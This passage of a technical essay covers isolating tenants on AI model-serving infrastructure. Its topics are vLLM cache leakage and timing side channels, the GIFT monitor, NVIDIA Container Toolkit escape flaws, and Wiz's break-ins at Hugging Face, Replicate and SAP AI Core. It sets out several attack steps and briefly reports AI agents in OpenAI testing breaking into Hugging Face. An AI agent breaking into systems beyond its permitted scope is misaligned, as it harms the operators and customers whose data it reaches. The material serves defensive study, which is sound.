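NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes a Triton server that is never directly exposed to an untrusted network. A gateway in front of it checks who is calling and what they may do, and Triton receives only trusted, validated requests. If such a gateway forwarded only ordinary inference requests, an outsider could not have used the shared-memory function that Wiz's exploit chain needed. An intruder who controlled the gateway, or any other machine that could connect to Triton, still could have.

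The prebuilt version of Triton enables a full set of functions, including shared memory, and NVIDIA leaves operators to remove what they don't need. Adding or replacing models while the server is running is off by default, which is safer because a Triton model can include code. NVIDIA warns that Triton doesn't sandbox this code, so it can use any files, credentials and network connections available to the process running it. Shared platforms that run customers' models have to guard against deliberately malicious ones.

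NVIDIA also recommends running the container as an ordinary user instead of root. Its images include a suitable account, which the operator selects when starting the container. Using it could have reduced the harm from the Pwn2Own flaw to the rest of the machine, but not to the models.

### One container, many users

Suppose the insurer also runs the server for two smaller insurers, and all three send claims to the same model. vLLM batches their requests together and stores the intermediate results in the same KV cache. The operating system applies a container's restrictions to processes, and the same processes serve all three companies. No container setting can give one company's request access to some blocks of the cache and deny it others, because only vLLM's own table records which request each block belongs to.

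Shi and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes the table can leak one user's information to another. They used a known flaw to run code in an older version of vLLM and altered the function that looks up a request's blocks so that it always returned the first request's blocks. They then sent two prompts at the same time, one introducing the user as Alice and the other as Bob, and the server greeted both as Alice. A monitoring system would have had trouble detecting the attack because the stolen information stayed on the GPU until it left in an ordinary answer to a legitimate user.

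Users can also learn about each other's prompts from response times alone. Like llama.cpp, vLLM reuses stored results when two prompts begin the same way, so a quick reply can confirm a guess about someone else's prompt. vLLM's developers cite research in which timing distinguished stored openings from new ones almost perfectly when the openings were only eight tokens long. Their remedy is a salt, a secret value that a client or gateway adds to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share stored results. The insurer could give each company its own salt, so that colleagues could still reuse each other's stored results but could no longer test guesses about another company's claims.

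vLLM does not add a salt unless the request includes one, and narrower sharing means more recalculation. A similar problem affects pictures. A client can label an image so that the server recognises it next time, but if two clients use the same label for different images, the second gets an answer based on the first one's image. vLLM leaves it to clients to choose labels that nobody can guess.

The simplest way to separate the companies is to give each its own server in its own container or virtual machine. But each server then needs its own copy of the weights in GPU memory. Three copies of a hypothetical 140-gigabyte model would need 420 gigabytes, and when one company's server is idle, the others cannot use its spare capacity. For these reasons, providers share one server between many customers, and researchers are looking for ways to separate users inside it.

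### GIFT: tracking who owns data on the GPU

vLLM's developers made about 7,500 changes to its code in a year, and Shi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to keep a program that large and fast-moving free of flaws. Their system, GIFT, assumes instead that an attacker may control the model server. It gives control of the GPUs to a much smaller program, the monitor, which has 5,600 lines of code and runs in a separate virtual machine.

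A prompt goes through GIFT as follows:

1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The model server schedules the encrypted request as usual. It can do this because it needs to know where the data is but not what it means.
3. The server asks the monitor to run a calculation on certain areas of GPU memory. The monitor looks up who owns the data in each area and refuses if the calculation would mix two users' data.
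4. If the monitor approves, it decrypts the input, starts the calculation on the GPU and records who owns the result.
5. Before any result leaves the GPU's protected surroundings, the monitor encrypts it with its owner's key.

In the attack with Alice and Bob, the altered server would send the monitor a request to combine Bob's prompt with Alice's part of the KV cache. The monitor would reject the request because its records would show different owners for the prompt and the cache.

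Checking the owner of every number would make the GPU far too slow. A user's data usually fills whole rows or blocks, so GIFT can keep one record for each. It also uses rules, worked out in advance, for how each GPU program moves data. For example, one common program adds the same set of model parameters to every row of a table, and its rule assigns each row of the result to the owner of the corresponding input row. For a table with *B* rows of *H* numbers, the traditional method takes 7 × *B* × *H* tracking operations, while GIFT takes 2 × *B* + 1. With 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of about 1.1 million. The monitor does this work on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier calculations, so most of it adds no delay.

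### GIFT's measured cost and its limits

Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with vLLM and with DistServe, another model server, on chat conversations, programming tasks and summaries of long texts. The largest models had 72 billion parameters on vLLM and 66 billion on DistServe. They also tested GIFT-CC, a version that uses confidential-computing hardware to protect users from the company that operates the machines. The table gives the largest loss of throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time:

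| Version and GPUs | Compared with | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT, up to eight A800s | unmodified server | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC, one H100 | unmodified server | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC, one H100 | server already on confidential hardware | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The largest loss, 10.7 per cent, occurred when GIFT-CC ran with speculative decoding, a technique for producing several tokens at once. The confidential hardware caused most of that loss, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1 per cent slower than a server already using the same hardware. The researchers had only one H100, so they could not test their largest models with GIFT-CC.

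These losses are small for the separation GIFT offers, but operators who share stored results between users might lose more. GIFT encrypts each token together with a random number, so the model server can't detect that two users' prompts begin the same way, and the monitor allows each piece of private data only one owner. Both would seem to prevent one user's request from reusing another's results. The paper does not list this kind of reuse among the features it tested. Preventing it should also stop users from guessing each other's prompts by timing, although the paper excludes such side channels from GIFT's guarantees, along with denial of service and altered answers.

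GIFT would take some work to adopt. Users' devices have to encrypt prompts themselves, which an ordinary web client does not do. The researchers wrote rules for 29 families of GPU programs partly by hand, and a new kind of program needs a new rule. If that program's source code is secret, they can only estimate the rule by observing the program, and might miss a way for data to leak. The method also fails if the model server needs to read or change prompts on the ordinary processor, unless the server's developers move that work to the monitor.

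The measurements cover speed. The paper explains why the monitor should refuse each kind of attack, but doesn't report an independent attempt to defeat it. GIFT is also meant to protect users' data, and Shi and colleagues did not evaluate it as a defence against weight theft.

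## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: isolation on GPU hosts

Operators often run model servers such as vLLM and Triton in containers, which can't use a GPU unless the host gives them access. On hosts with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a free set of libraries and utilities, sets up that access. Parts of the toolkit run as root on the host while Docker or a similar program creates a container. Researchers found several serious flaws in the toolkit between 2024 and 2026. One of them, CVE-2025-23266, let an attacker use a container image to take over the host.

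### How a container gets a GPU

Programs use a GPU through its driver, the software in the host's kernel that controls the device. Linux represents the GPU as device files, which a program opens to send commands to the driver. An ordinary container has none of these files, and its control group would block access to them anyway. *Container NVIDIA GPU* (ssup2) shows the permissions of a container with four GPUs. It can read and write seven device files, one for each GPU and three that the GPUs share.

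The container also needs NVIDIA libraries that match the host's driver. Developers can't simply put these in the image, because the same image may run on hosts with different driver versions. The toolkit therefore makes the host's copies visible inside the container.

Docker normally uses a small program called runC to create containers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that, with the toolkit installed, Docker instead calls an NVIDIA program that adds a hook to the container's configuration and then calls runC. A hook is a program that runC starts at a set point in a container's life. In the original design, runC runs the hook after creating the container and before starting the container's own program. The hook reads which GPUs the container should receive, then calls another tool to add them.

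The hook has to run on the host with root privileges, because a container that could give itself access to devices would not be isolated. The toolkit therefore joins runC and the kernel in the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must work correctly for a protection to hold. GPU access also lets programs in the container send commands directly to NVIDIA's driver, so a flaw in the driver could give them another way to escape the container.

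Bugs in the toolkit can weaken isolation even without an attack. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.18.2 fixed a bug that gave a container configured to have no GPUs access to every GPU on the host.

### How an image could control a root process

CVE-2025-23266 involved a hook for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. An image may contain newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver was built for, and the hook lets the container use them. The flaw was in what the hook accepted from the image:

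1. Whoever builds an image can store environment variables in it. This is normally harmless, because the variables affect only programs inside the container.
2. When a host started a GPU container, runC ran the CUDA hook on the host as root.
3. The hook inherited the image's environment variables. Some variables control which code a program loads when it starts.
4. The image could therefore make the hook load code that the image's author had supplied, and that code ran as root on the host.

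Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that hooks of the original type start with clean settings, while the type NVIDIA used here inherits the image's settings unless the developer prevents it. An outsider could use a trusted program's access for their own purposes, as with the browser in the attack on Ray.

The attacker's code runs before the container's own program starts. Dropped capabilities and system-call filters don't stop this, because they restrict the processes in the container and the hook runs outside it. The attacker doesn't need a kernel flaw either.

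### Versions, dates and a confusing clause

Two Wiz researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari, demonstrated the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. They won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz says it reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, while the contest's organiser gives the date as 5 June in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). Wiz is probably using the contest date.

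NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz released a working example two days later. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces the bulletin, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit was vulnerable up to version 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. The GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes machines, was vulnerable up to version 25.3.0, and NVIDIA fixed it in 25.3.1.

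Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable too. This is probably a mistake, since Wiz's instructions for people who can't upgrade apply to versions "prior to 25.3.1", and The Hacker News gives the same versions as NVIDIA.

A second disagreement concerns which versions are vulnerable in CDI mode. CDI, the Container Device Interface, is a standard way to describe what a container needs to use a device. NVIDIA's list of affected versions says "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* takes this to mean that users of CDI mode were safe from 1.17.5 onwards. The more natural reading is that versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode and later ones in every mode. The release notes support this reading, because NVIDIA added the CUDA hook in 1.17.5. An operator running 1.17.6 in CDI mode who followed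 BeyondMachines could therefore have left a vulnerable host unpatched.

Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the CUDA hook, but NVIDIA only introduced that setting in 1.17.5, so it didn't help those running older versions in CDI mode. The release notes wouldn't have alerted a busy administrator either, since they describe 1.17.8 as a bugfix release and don't mention the vulnerability.

### A feature that caused trouble twice

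Wiz had found an earlier escape, CVE-2024-0132, after asking whether customers who share a GPU could reach each other's models and prompts. It set that question aside when it saw how many potential ways there were to attack the toolkit. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* describes a race condition in which a malicious image can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. With the default configuration, such an image could gain access to the host's files.

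NVIDIA released a fix, version 1.16.2, in September 2024. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that this fix was incomplete. The bypass was designated CVE-2025-23359. Yupeng's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) locates this second flaw in the toolkit's support for the newer CUDA libraries in an image. According to NVIDIA's record in the GCVE vulnerability database, the fix for this second flaw stopped the toolkit from using those libraries by default.

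NVIDIA closed that escape in version 1.17.4 by removing the feature. In the next release, NVIDIA restored the feature with a new hook, which opened another escape in the toolkit's default mode. Wiz then exploited this hook at Pwn2Own.

NVIDIA's July 2025 bulletin also covered CVE-2025-23267, in which a different hook could follow a misleading link planted in an image. Another race condition, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026.

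| Flaw | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | up to 1.16.1, except with CDI | 1.16.2, incompletely | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | up to 1.17.3, except with CDI | 1.17.4 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 1.17.5 to 1.17.7; older versions only in CDI mode | 1.17.8 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | 1.17.5 to 1.17.7; older versions only in CDI mode | 1.17.8 | 8.5 |
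| CVE-2026-24260 | up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | 8.5 |

The public descriptions of the 2026 flaw don't call it a container escape, but it is scored as one whose damage can spread beyond the toolkit. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 contains the fix. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), which lists no fixed version and advises users to wait for one, is out of date on this point. By 13 November OffSeq had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

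Before 1.17.8, the only release free of the first four flaws was 1.17.4, and only outside CDI mode. According to OffSeq, CVE-2026-24260 affects every version up to 1.19.0. Even an operator who installed each update on the day it appeared would therefore have been running a version with a serious flaw until 1.19.1.

NVIDIA has also reduced what a flawed hook can do. Since version 1.17.7, one hook has run in its own namespaces. Later versions let operators turn off individual hooks in CDI mode, which became the default in 1.18.0.

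### Two customers on one host

The insurer might rent two GPUs from a cloud provider that runs several customers' containers on an eight-GPU machine. Another customer on that machine submits an image that exploits CVE-2025-23266. When the provider's system starts the image, that customer gets root access to the host. He can then copy the weight files from the insurer's container and read the insurer's prompts, credentials and decrypted weights from memory. Wiz warns that an attacker could steal or alter the models and data of every customer on the same hardware.

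Giving each customer separate GPUs doesn't prevent this, because root on the host controls all the containers and the driver. Version 1.20.1 of the toolkit can cap each container's GPU memory, but that only stops customers from using memory that others need. The insurer's API keys and its proxy's allow-list don't help either, because the attacker never sends a request to the insurer's model server.

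The insurer can't install the fix, because the toolkit belongs to the provider. It can ask the provider whether customers share a kernel, or it can pay for a whole machine. This dependence on providers is also why the details of CVE-2024-0132 stayed under embargo for an extended period, which, according to Wiz, gave NVIDIA and the cloud providers time to deal with the vulnerability.

The risk is much smaller if the insurer owns the machine and runs only images that its own engineers build. An attacker would first have to tamper with an image or one of its components. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 shows that this can happen.

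Escaping the container may still add little to a theft, especially if the machine runs nothing else. A tampered image that serves the claims model can already read the model's weights and the clerks' prompts. Root access to the host would also expose neighbouring containers and the host's own credentials, and would make the attacker harder to detect.

CVE-2025-23266 also does not directly help an attacker who breaks into a model server that is already running, for example through a flaw in vLLM. The hook reads the image's settings when runC creates the container, so the attacker would have to alter the image or start a new container. A mounted Docker socket would let them start one, but it would also let them take over the host without using this flaw.

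### Why internet exposure is a poor guide

Administrators with many machines to patch often begin with those reachable from the internet. This works well for some GPU software, such as DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes a GPU's temperature, memory use and errors to monitoring systems. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed it to the internet without a login (*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Help Net Security, 2026). About a quarter of them also exposed functions that might crash the exporter if an outsider sent enough requests. Closing the port to outsiders removes that threat, so a scan for open ports shows roughly which hosts to patch first.

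The same scan would rank the toolkit's hosts in the wrong order. A GPU machine with no public address can still download a malicious image from a public library, and the attack begins when the host runs it. Attackers could also trick a developer into running a malicious image, or replace a legitimate one in a company's own image store. Wiz advises operators to ignore internet exposure for this flaw and begin with hosts likely to run images from untrusted or public sources.

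Severity scores don't settle the order either. In scoring CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA assumes an attacker on an adjacent network, whereas Zero Day Initiative describes a local attacker who can already run code on the machine. For CVE-2026-24260, Red Hat assumes an attacker with limited privileges, while Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) bases its score on one with no privileges who needs somebody else to take an action. All four descriptions could fit a person who gets an image to run, but an operator can't learn from them who is able to do that on a particular host.

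General forecasts have the same weakness. GCVE (2025) includes CISA's July 2025 assessment, which recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but rated the potential damage as total. It also gives an October 2026 estimate of a 3.3 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. The risk is higher than that for a provider that routinely runs strangers' images and lower for a company with one private model server. The Hacker News quotes Wiz's claim that the flaw affected 37 per cent of cloud environments, but that figure doesn't show how many of them let strangers supply images.

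### Running without root, approving images and patching

Running a model server's container as an ordinary user, as NVIDIA advises for Triton, gives an intruder fewer ways to attack the kernel. But it would not have stopped CVE-2025-23266, because the toolkit's hook ran as root regardless of which user the container's program ran as. Running Docker itself without root gives more protection, because its hooks should then have only the privileges of the account that started Docker.

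Restricting which images a host will run removes the attacker's easiest route. The insurer could accept only images from its own store, identified by their exact contents rather than a tag such as "latest", and limit who can add them. This would have kept a stranger's image off the host even before NVIDIA knew about the flaw. The defence still relies on trusting the people and build systems that can add images, and a signature doesn't help when an attacker controls the signing process, as LiteLLM's customers learned. A provider whose business is running customers' images can't use this defence.

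Patching closes reported flaws, but users who promptly patched CVE-2024-0132 were still vulnerable to a bypass of the fix until February 2025. Fixes also reach users at different speeds because many install the toolkit through their Linux distribution. For CVE-2025-23267, Vulners' *CVE-2025-23267* dates Amazon's update to 17 July 2025 and SUSE's to 25 November, 133 days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026) lists a February 2026 update that still covered CVE-2024-0132.

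### When a container is enough

Wiz concludes that containers "should not be relied upon as the sole means of isolation" and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in the warning, but the toolkit's history supports it, as do flaws in software that every container uses. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runC that are unrelated to GPUs. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old kernel flaw that iThome categorises under container escapes.

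Some companies go further and claim that containers are no longer a security boundary. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count overstates the risk to containers, because it must include many flaws in parts of the kernel that a container can't reach. Exploiting the article's main example, CVE-2026-72018, requires a network administration privilege that Docker doesn't grant by default. An attacker in a well-configured container still needs a flaw they can exploit from inside it, and many attackers don't have one.

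Stronger barriers than ordinary containers can also fail, and they can be awkward to combine with GPUs. In September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, its isolated environment for AI agents, that let a malicious guest reach files on the host (Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026)). Until version 1.20.1 of the toolkit, a bug in one of its hooks prevented GPU containers from starting under gVisor, a program that shields the host's kernel from containers. A second barrier is still worthwhile when a provider runs strangers' code, because the other customer on the insurer's rented machine would need to exploit two flaws instead of one.

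For a company that runs only its own code on its own machines, an ordinary container is a reasonable choice. An attacker must first get past the company's control over its images or break into a running server, so the container is not the only barrier. If an attacker does break into a server, the container still protects the other programs on the machine, and CVE-2025-23266 would not have helped the attacker escape the container.

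That reasoning fails when an engineer tries out a public image on the machine that holds the claims model. The company can allow such experiments without rebuilding its whole system by running unfamiliar images on a separate GPU machine that has no production weights and no credentials to access them.

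## Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core: separating customers on shared hosting

A company that hosts other people's models has to run unfamiliar code as part of its business. In 2024 Wiz published investigations of three such platforms. Hugging Face keeps a public library of models and runs many of them for visitors. Replicate runs customers' models behind an API. SAP AI Core lets the software company's customers train and run models on its machines. On each platform, Wiz's researchers started as ordinary users, ran their own code, and found a way towards other customers' data, mostly through the network, a shared queue or a cloud identity rather than by breaking the container itself.

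### Why an uploaded model counts as a program

A model file can contain code as well as weights. Many PyTorch models use pickle, the Python format that made the channels between vLLM's workers dangerous, so loading a model can let the file's author run code on the host.

Other platforms accept whole programs. Replicate's customers use a tool called Cog to package a model, its libraries and a small web server into a container image. Hugging Face's Spaces service builds and hosts an application from the customer's build instructions. SAP AI Core runs customers' training jobs, which are programs by definition.

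Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels the ones it considers dangerous, but Wiz found that Hugging Face would still run them. The label helps someone deciding whether to download a model but doesn't protect a server that loads the file anyway. Hugging Face says it considered banning pickle but chose to scan, warn and strengthen the areas where models run, because so many developers still use the format. VirusTotal (2025), a file-scanning service that works with Hugging Face, has since been adding more tools that look for unsafe model files.

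Hugging Face also promotes Safetensors, a format designed to store weights without executable code. A host that accepted only Safetensors files and loaded them with its own model server would not have to run customers' code. This is probably the easiest protection for a platform that serves standard models to adopt. It would not have helped Replicate or SAP, because their customers were paying to run their own programs.

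### Hugging Face: a machine's identity and a shared registry

Wiz's researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, so that it would run their commands when loaded. They uploaded it as a private model and sent it a question through the Inference API, Hugging Face's service for trying out models. When Hugging Face loaded the file, the researchers gained control of a container.

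The container ran in a pod, a Kubernetes group of one or more containers, on a cluster in Amazon's cloud. From the pod, the researchers could reach the metadata service, which supplied the credentials of the whole machine. They exchanged these for a Kubernetes token with the machine's rights, listed the other pods on the cluster and read secrets stored there. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

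The steps Wiz published involve no flaw in the kernel or the container runtime, although Wiz says it used "container escape techniques". The container's limits on files and processes could have been working correctly, since the researchers only had to send a network request that nobody had blocked. They showed that the secrets let them move further into the cluster, and concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. In a shorter entry on the incident, Wiz adds Spaces applications and datasets to what an attacker could have reached.

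The researchers found that Spaces isolated running applications well, but not the earlier stage in which Hugging Face built an application's image. The build process could connect to an internal registry, a store of finished images that other customers' applications also used, and could download or overwrite every image in it. An attacker could have replaced another company's application with an altered one, which would then have received that company's data.

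Wiz recommended using a setting that blocks pods from reaching the metadata service and requiring a login for internal registries. Hugging Face says it resolved all the issues and separated the areas in which models run, but it does not describe the individual fixes. The company had become a Wiz customer, so the two accounts are not fully independent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's incident report.

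### Replicate: a neighbour on the same network

The researchers uploaded a malicious Cog image to Replicate and had root access inside their container. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the container's pod had no special privileges, so they could not easily escape to the host machine. The pod also had no Kubernetes account, so they could not send commands to the cluster.

*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), describes a further precaution. A trusted program called director runs beside each model, passes it instructions, and handles its communication with the rest of Replicate. The two ran in separate containers and could not see each other's processes. But they shared a network namespace, as containers in the same Kubernetes pod do, so the researchers could watch director's traffic. One unencrypted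 connection led to a queue that held many customers' requests and answers.

The researchers never found the queue's password, so they inserted commands into the connection that director had already opened. To avoid touching customers' data, they tried this on a request from a second account of their own. They received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers and sent questions to their private models. This would have exposed personal data in prompts and given the attacker material for imitating a model, though it did not give direct access to weight files.

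Replicate's staff knew that internal traffic should be encrypted, but they postponed the work because they thought network isolation protected the queue in the meantime. They had missed that the model and director shared a namespace, which left a gap in that isolation.

On 2 February 2024, Replicate removed the two capabilities that gave model containers privileged access to the network. This was less than a day after Wiz advised it to do so and just over two weeks after Wiz first reported the flaw. Since 20 February, Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone but Wiz had known of the flaw or used it.

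*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes how Wiz later escaped a Replicate container through NVIDIA's GPU tooling and again reached the same kind of queue. Encryption protects traffic from another customer who is eavesdropping, but not from an intruder who can read the files and memory of a trusted program that sends or receives it.

### SAP AI Core: open services behind a proxy

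SAP AI Core customers describe a training job in a file, and the service starts a pod to run it. Wiz's researchers could therefore run their own code without exploiting a vulnerability. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, SAP rejected the dangerous settings they tried first, such as running as root, and a proxy in the pod blocked nearly all access to the internal network.

The ban on root held throughout the first part of the attack. The proxy's restrictions did not. SAP let customers choose any user number except root's, and the network rules exempted the number that belonged to the proxy, because the proxy had to be able to send traffic. The researchers ran their job under that number, and the restrictions no longer applied to them. They then found several internal services that accepted requests from anyone who could connect:

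- A log server disclosed Amazon credentials, which opened a large store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
- Six file shares held training data and code in a folder for each customer, which the researchers could view and edit.
- A deployment service disclosed passwords to SAP's stores of images and software. It also installed whatever they sent it, which made them administrators of the whole cluster.

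An administrator of the cluster could have copied customers' models, datasets and code, or changed the answers their models gave. The damage could also have spread beyond AI Core, because customers stored credentials there so that training jobs could fetch their data. When the researchers looked up their own account's credentials, they found the keys to their Amazon account, SAP database and Docker library in plain text. Someone running a training job on AI Core could therefore have used another customer's keys to break into that customer's database.

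SAP took longer than Replicate to fix its flaws. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant secrets by 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data.

Wiz argues that requiring logins for the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. Its findings support this, since the proxy was the only serious obstacle between a paying customer and the rest of the platform.

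### gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

None of the three investigations in 2024 relied on a kernel flaw, but a platform that runs strangers' code every day should expect someone to try to exploit one. It can strengthen the barrier around each customer in two main ways.

gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When a tenant's program asks to open a file or start a process, gVisor handles most of the request itself, so the program has little direct contact with the host's kernel. Kata Containers instead starts a small virtual machine for each pod, with a complete Linux kernel of its own. Firecracker is a program for creating and running small virtual machines of this kind.

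Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* offers both gVisor and Kata Containers on Google's Kubernetes service, and its documentation compares them directly:

| | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel functions available to the tenant | a subset of Linux's | all of Linux's |
| Start time | under 0.2 seconds | about 1 to 2 seconds |
| Extra resources per pod | varies, with low base memory | a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory |
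| GPUs | selected models, CUDA programs only | not supported |
| Cluster metadata on the machine | blocked | reachable until the operator adds a network rule |

These are Google's figures for its own service. A host that ran 100 small programs on one machine with Kata Containers would lose 25 processor cores and about 13 gigabytes of memory. The same per-program overhead hardly matters on a machine running two or four large model servers.

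A customer who moved from gVisor to the stronger-sounding virtual machine without adding the rule in the table's last row would reopen a route to the machine's metadata service. Wiz got into Hugging Face's cluster through this kind of service. Google Cloud also warns that databases, storage drivers and other services outside either kind of sandbox need their own protection.

GPUs complicate the choice. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that a proxy inside the sandbox passes a program's GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host. The project itself describes the overhead as negligible. Because the commands still reach the host's driver, gVisor does not protect against every flaw in it, though it still shields the rest of the kernel. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, explicitly excluded any extra isolation between GPU programs. Google advises against letting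 sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU.

With passthrough, the host gives a virtual machine a whole GPU, which is controlled by an NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine rather than the host's. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's driver gains control of the virtual machine's kernel, not the host's. The host needs an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can read and write, because a tenant could otherwise use the GPU to reach the host's memory.

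Google's service does not support GPUs with Kata Containers, but this is a limit of the service rather than of Cloud Hypervisor, the program Google uses to run these virtual machines. Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* notes that Cloud Hypervisor supports GPU passthrough. A Firecracker contributor, ShadowCurse (2026), proposed passthrough for GPUs and other devices in the spring, but the proposal was still open in June. Under the proposal, operators could not save a virtual machine with a GPU attached and restore it later, a method hosting companies use to start small virtual machines quickly.

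Passthrough also makes idle customers expensive to host. Unikraft, which sells a platform for small virtual machines, introduced NVIDIA GPUs in August (*Release 12*, 2026). Each GPU stays assigned to a customer's virtual machine until the customer deletes the machine, even while the machine is switched off. According to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, a GPU also cannot switch to passthrough until every program on the host has stopped using it, including NVIDIA's background services.

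### What the 2026 kernel flaws mean for shared hosts

In 2026 researchers published an unusual number of ways to become root on Linux. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* listed nine vulnerabilities by July. Exploit code was public for all nine, and attackers were using two of them. Each had a patch, but operators have to install it, which usually means restarting a machine that is running customers' workloads.

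Operators may have little time to respond to a kernel vulnerability such as Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, writes that a short script gave root access on nearly every Linux system shipped since 2017. Researchers disclosed the vulnerability on 29 April, and two days later Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit in the wild that affected cloud systems and Kubernetes. Many Linux distributions had no patch when the exploit appeared, but updating Docker to version 29.4.3 could protect containers on unpatched kernels. Operators can therefore sometimes tighten container restrictions before a new kernel is ready.

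A patch also protects customers much less if operators are slow to install it. CVE-2026-23111 allowed an ordinary user to become root and break out of a container. The kernel's developers fixed it on 5 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that two security firms published exploits, in April and June. A host still unpatched four months after the fix was open to any customer who could follow the published instructions.

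An attacker doesn't have to break into a hosting platform to use such a flaw, because he can rent a container and wait for the next exploit. This is a strong argument for giving each tenant a separate kernel. Srnka is head of engineering at E2B, which sells isolated environments for running code, so his claim that its product was unaffected also promotes it. Separating kernels is still sound in principle, because root on a virtual machine's own kernel is not the same as root on the host.

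The ninth entry on the university's list, Januscape, affected virtual machines themselves. This 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, could let a tenant take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. According to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attacker needed root inside a virtual machine, which tenants usually have, and the host had to offer nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* adds that the flaw affected only Intel and AMD processors, and that the published code crashed the host, though there were some reports of a full exploit.

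Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) describes how this affected a platform whose tenants run in virtual machines. When the flaw became public on 6 July, no patched version of the platform's operating system existed, and operators could only turn off nested virtualisation. A patched kernel later removed the flaw.

Google's small virtual machines need nested virtualisation because they run inside larger virtual machines that Google rents out. A platform built this way relies on its cloud provider to patch the underlying hypervisor, but it does not have to offer nesting to its own tenants. A platform that owns its hardware can leave nesting off everywhere. Judging by the university's descriptions, the other eight entries would have given an attacker root only within his own virtual machine, so giving each tenant a separate virtual machine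 would still have prevented most of the harm these flaws could do on a shared host.

### A design for two tenants

Suppose the insurance company hosts models for two smaller insurers, Ash and Birch. Each sends its own model as a pickle file, which the company has to treat as a program. The company owns one machine with two GPUs and sets it up as follows:

1. Ash and Birch each get a virtual machine with one whole GPU. Nested virtualisation is off. The gateway, the request queues and all other trusted programs run elsewhere.
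2. Each virtual machine has its own identity. Ash's credential identifies Ash and carries no rights over the host, the cluster or the company's cloud account.
3. The storage system lets Ash's credential read the files of Ash's model. It cannot change them or read anything else.
4. The host drops all network traffic to and from a virtual machine except what a rule allows, an arrangement called default deny. Requests may come in from the gateway, and the virtual machine may fetch its model from storage.

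The fourth layer has to be on the host or the network equipment, where a customer can't alter it. SAP's restrictions failed because the customer controlled a setting that determined whether they applied.

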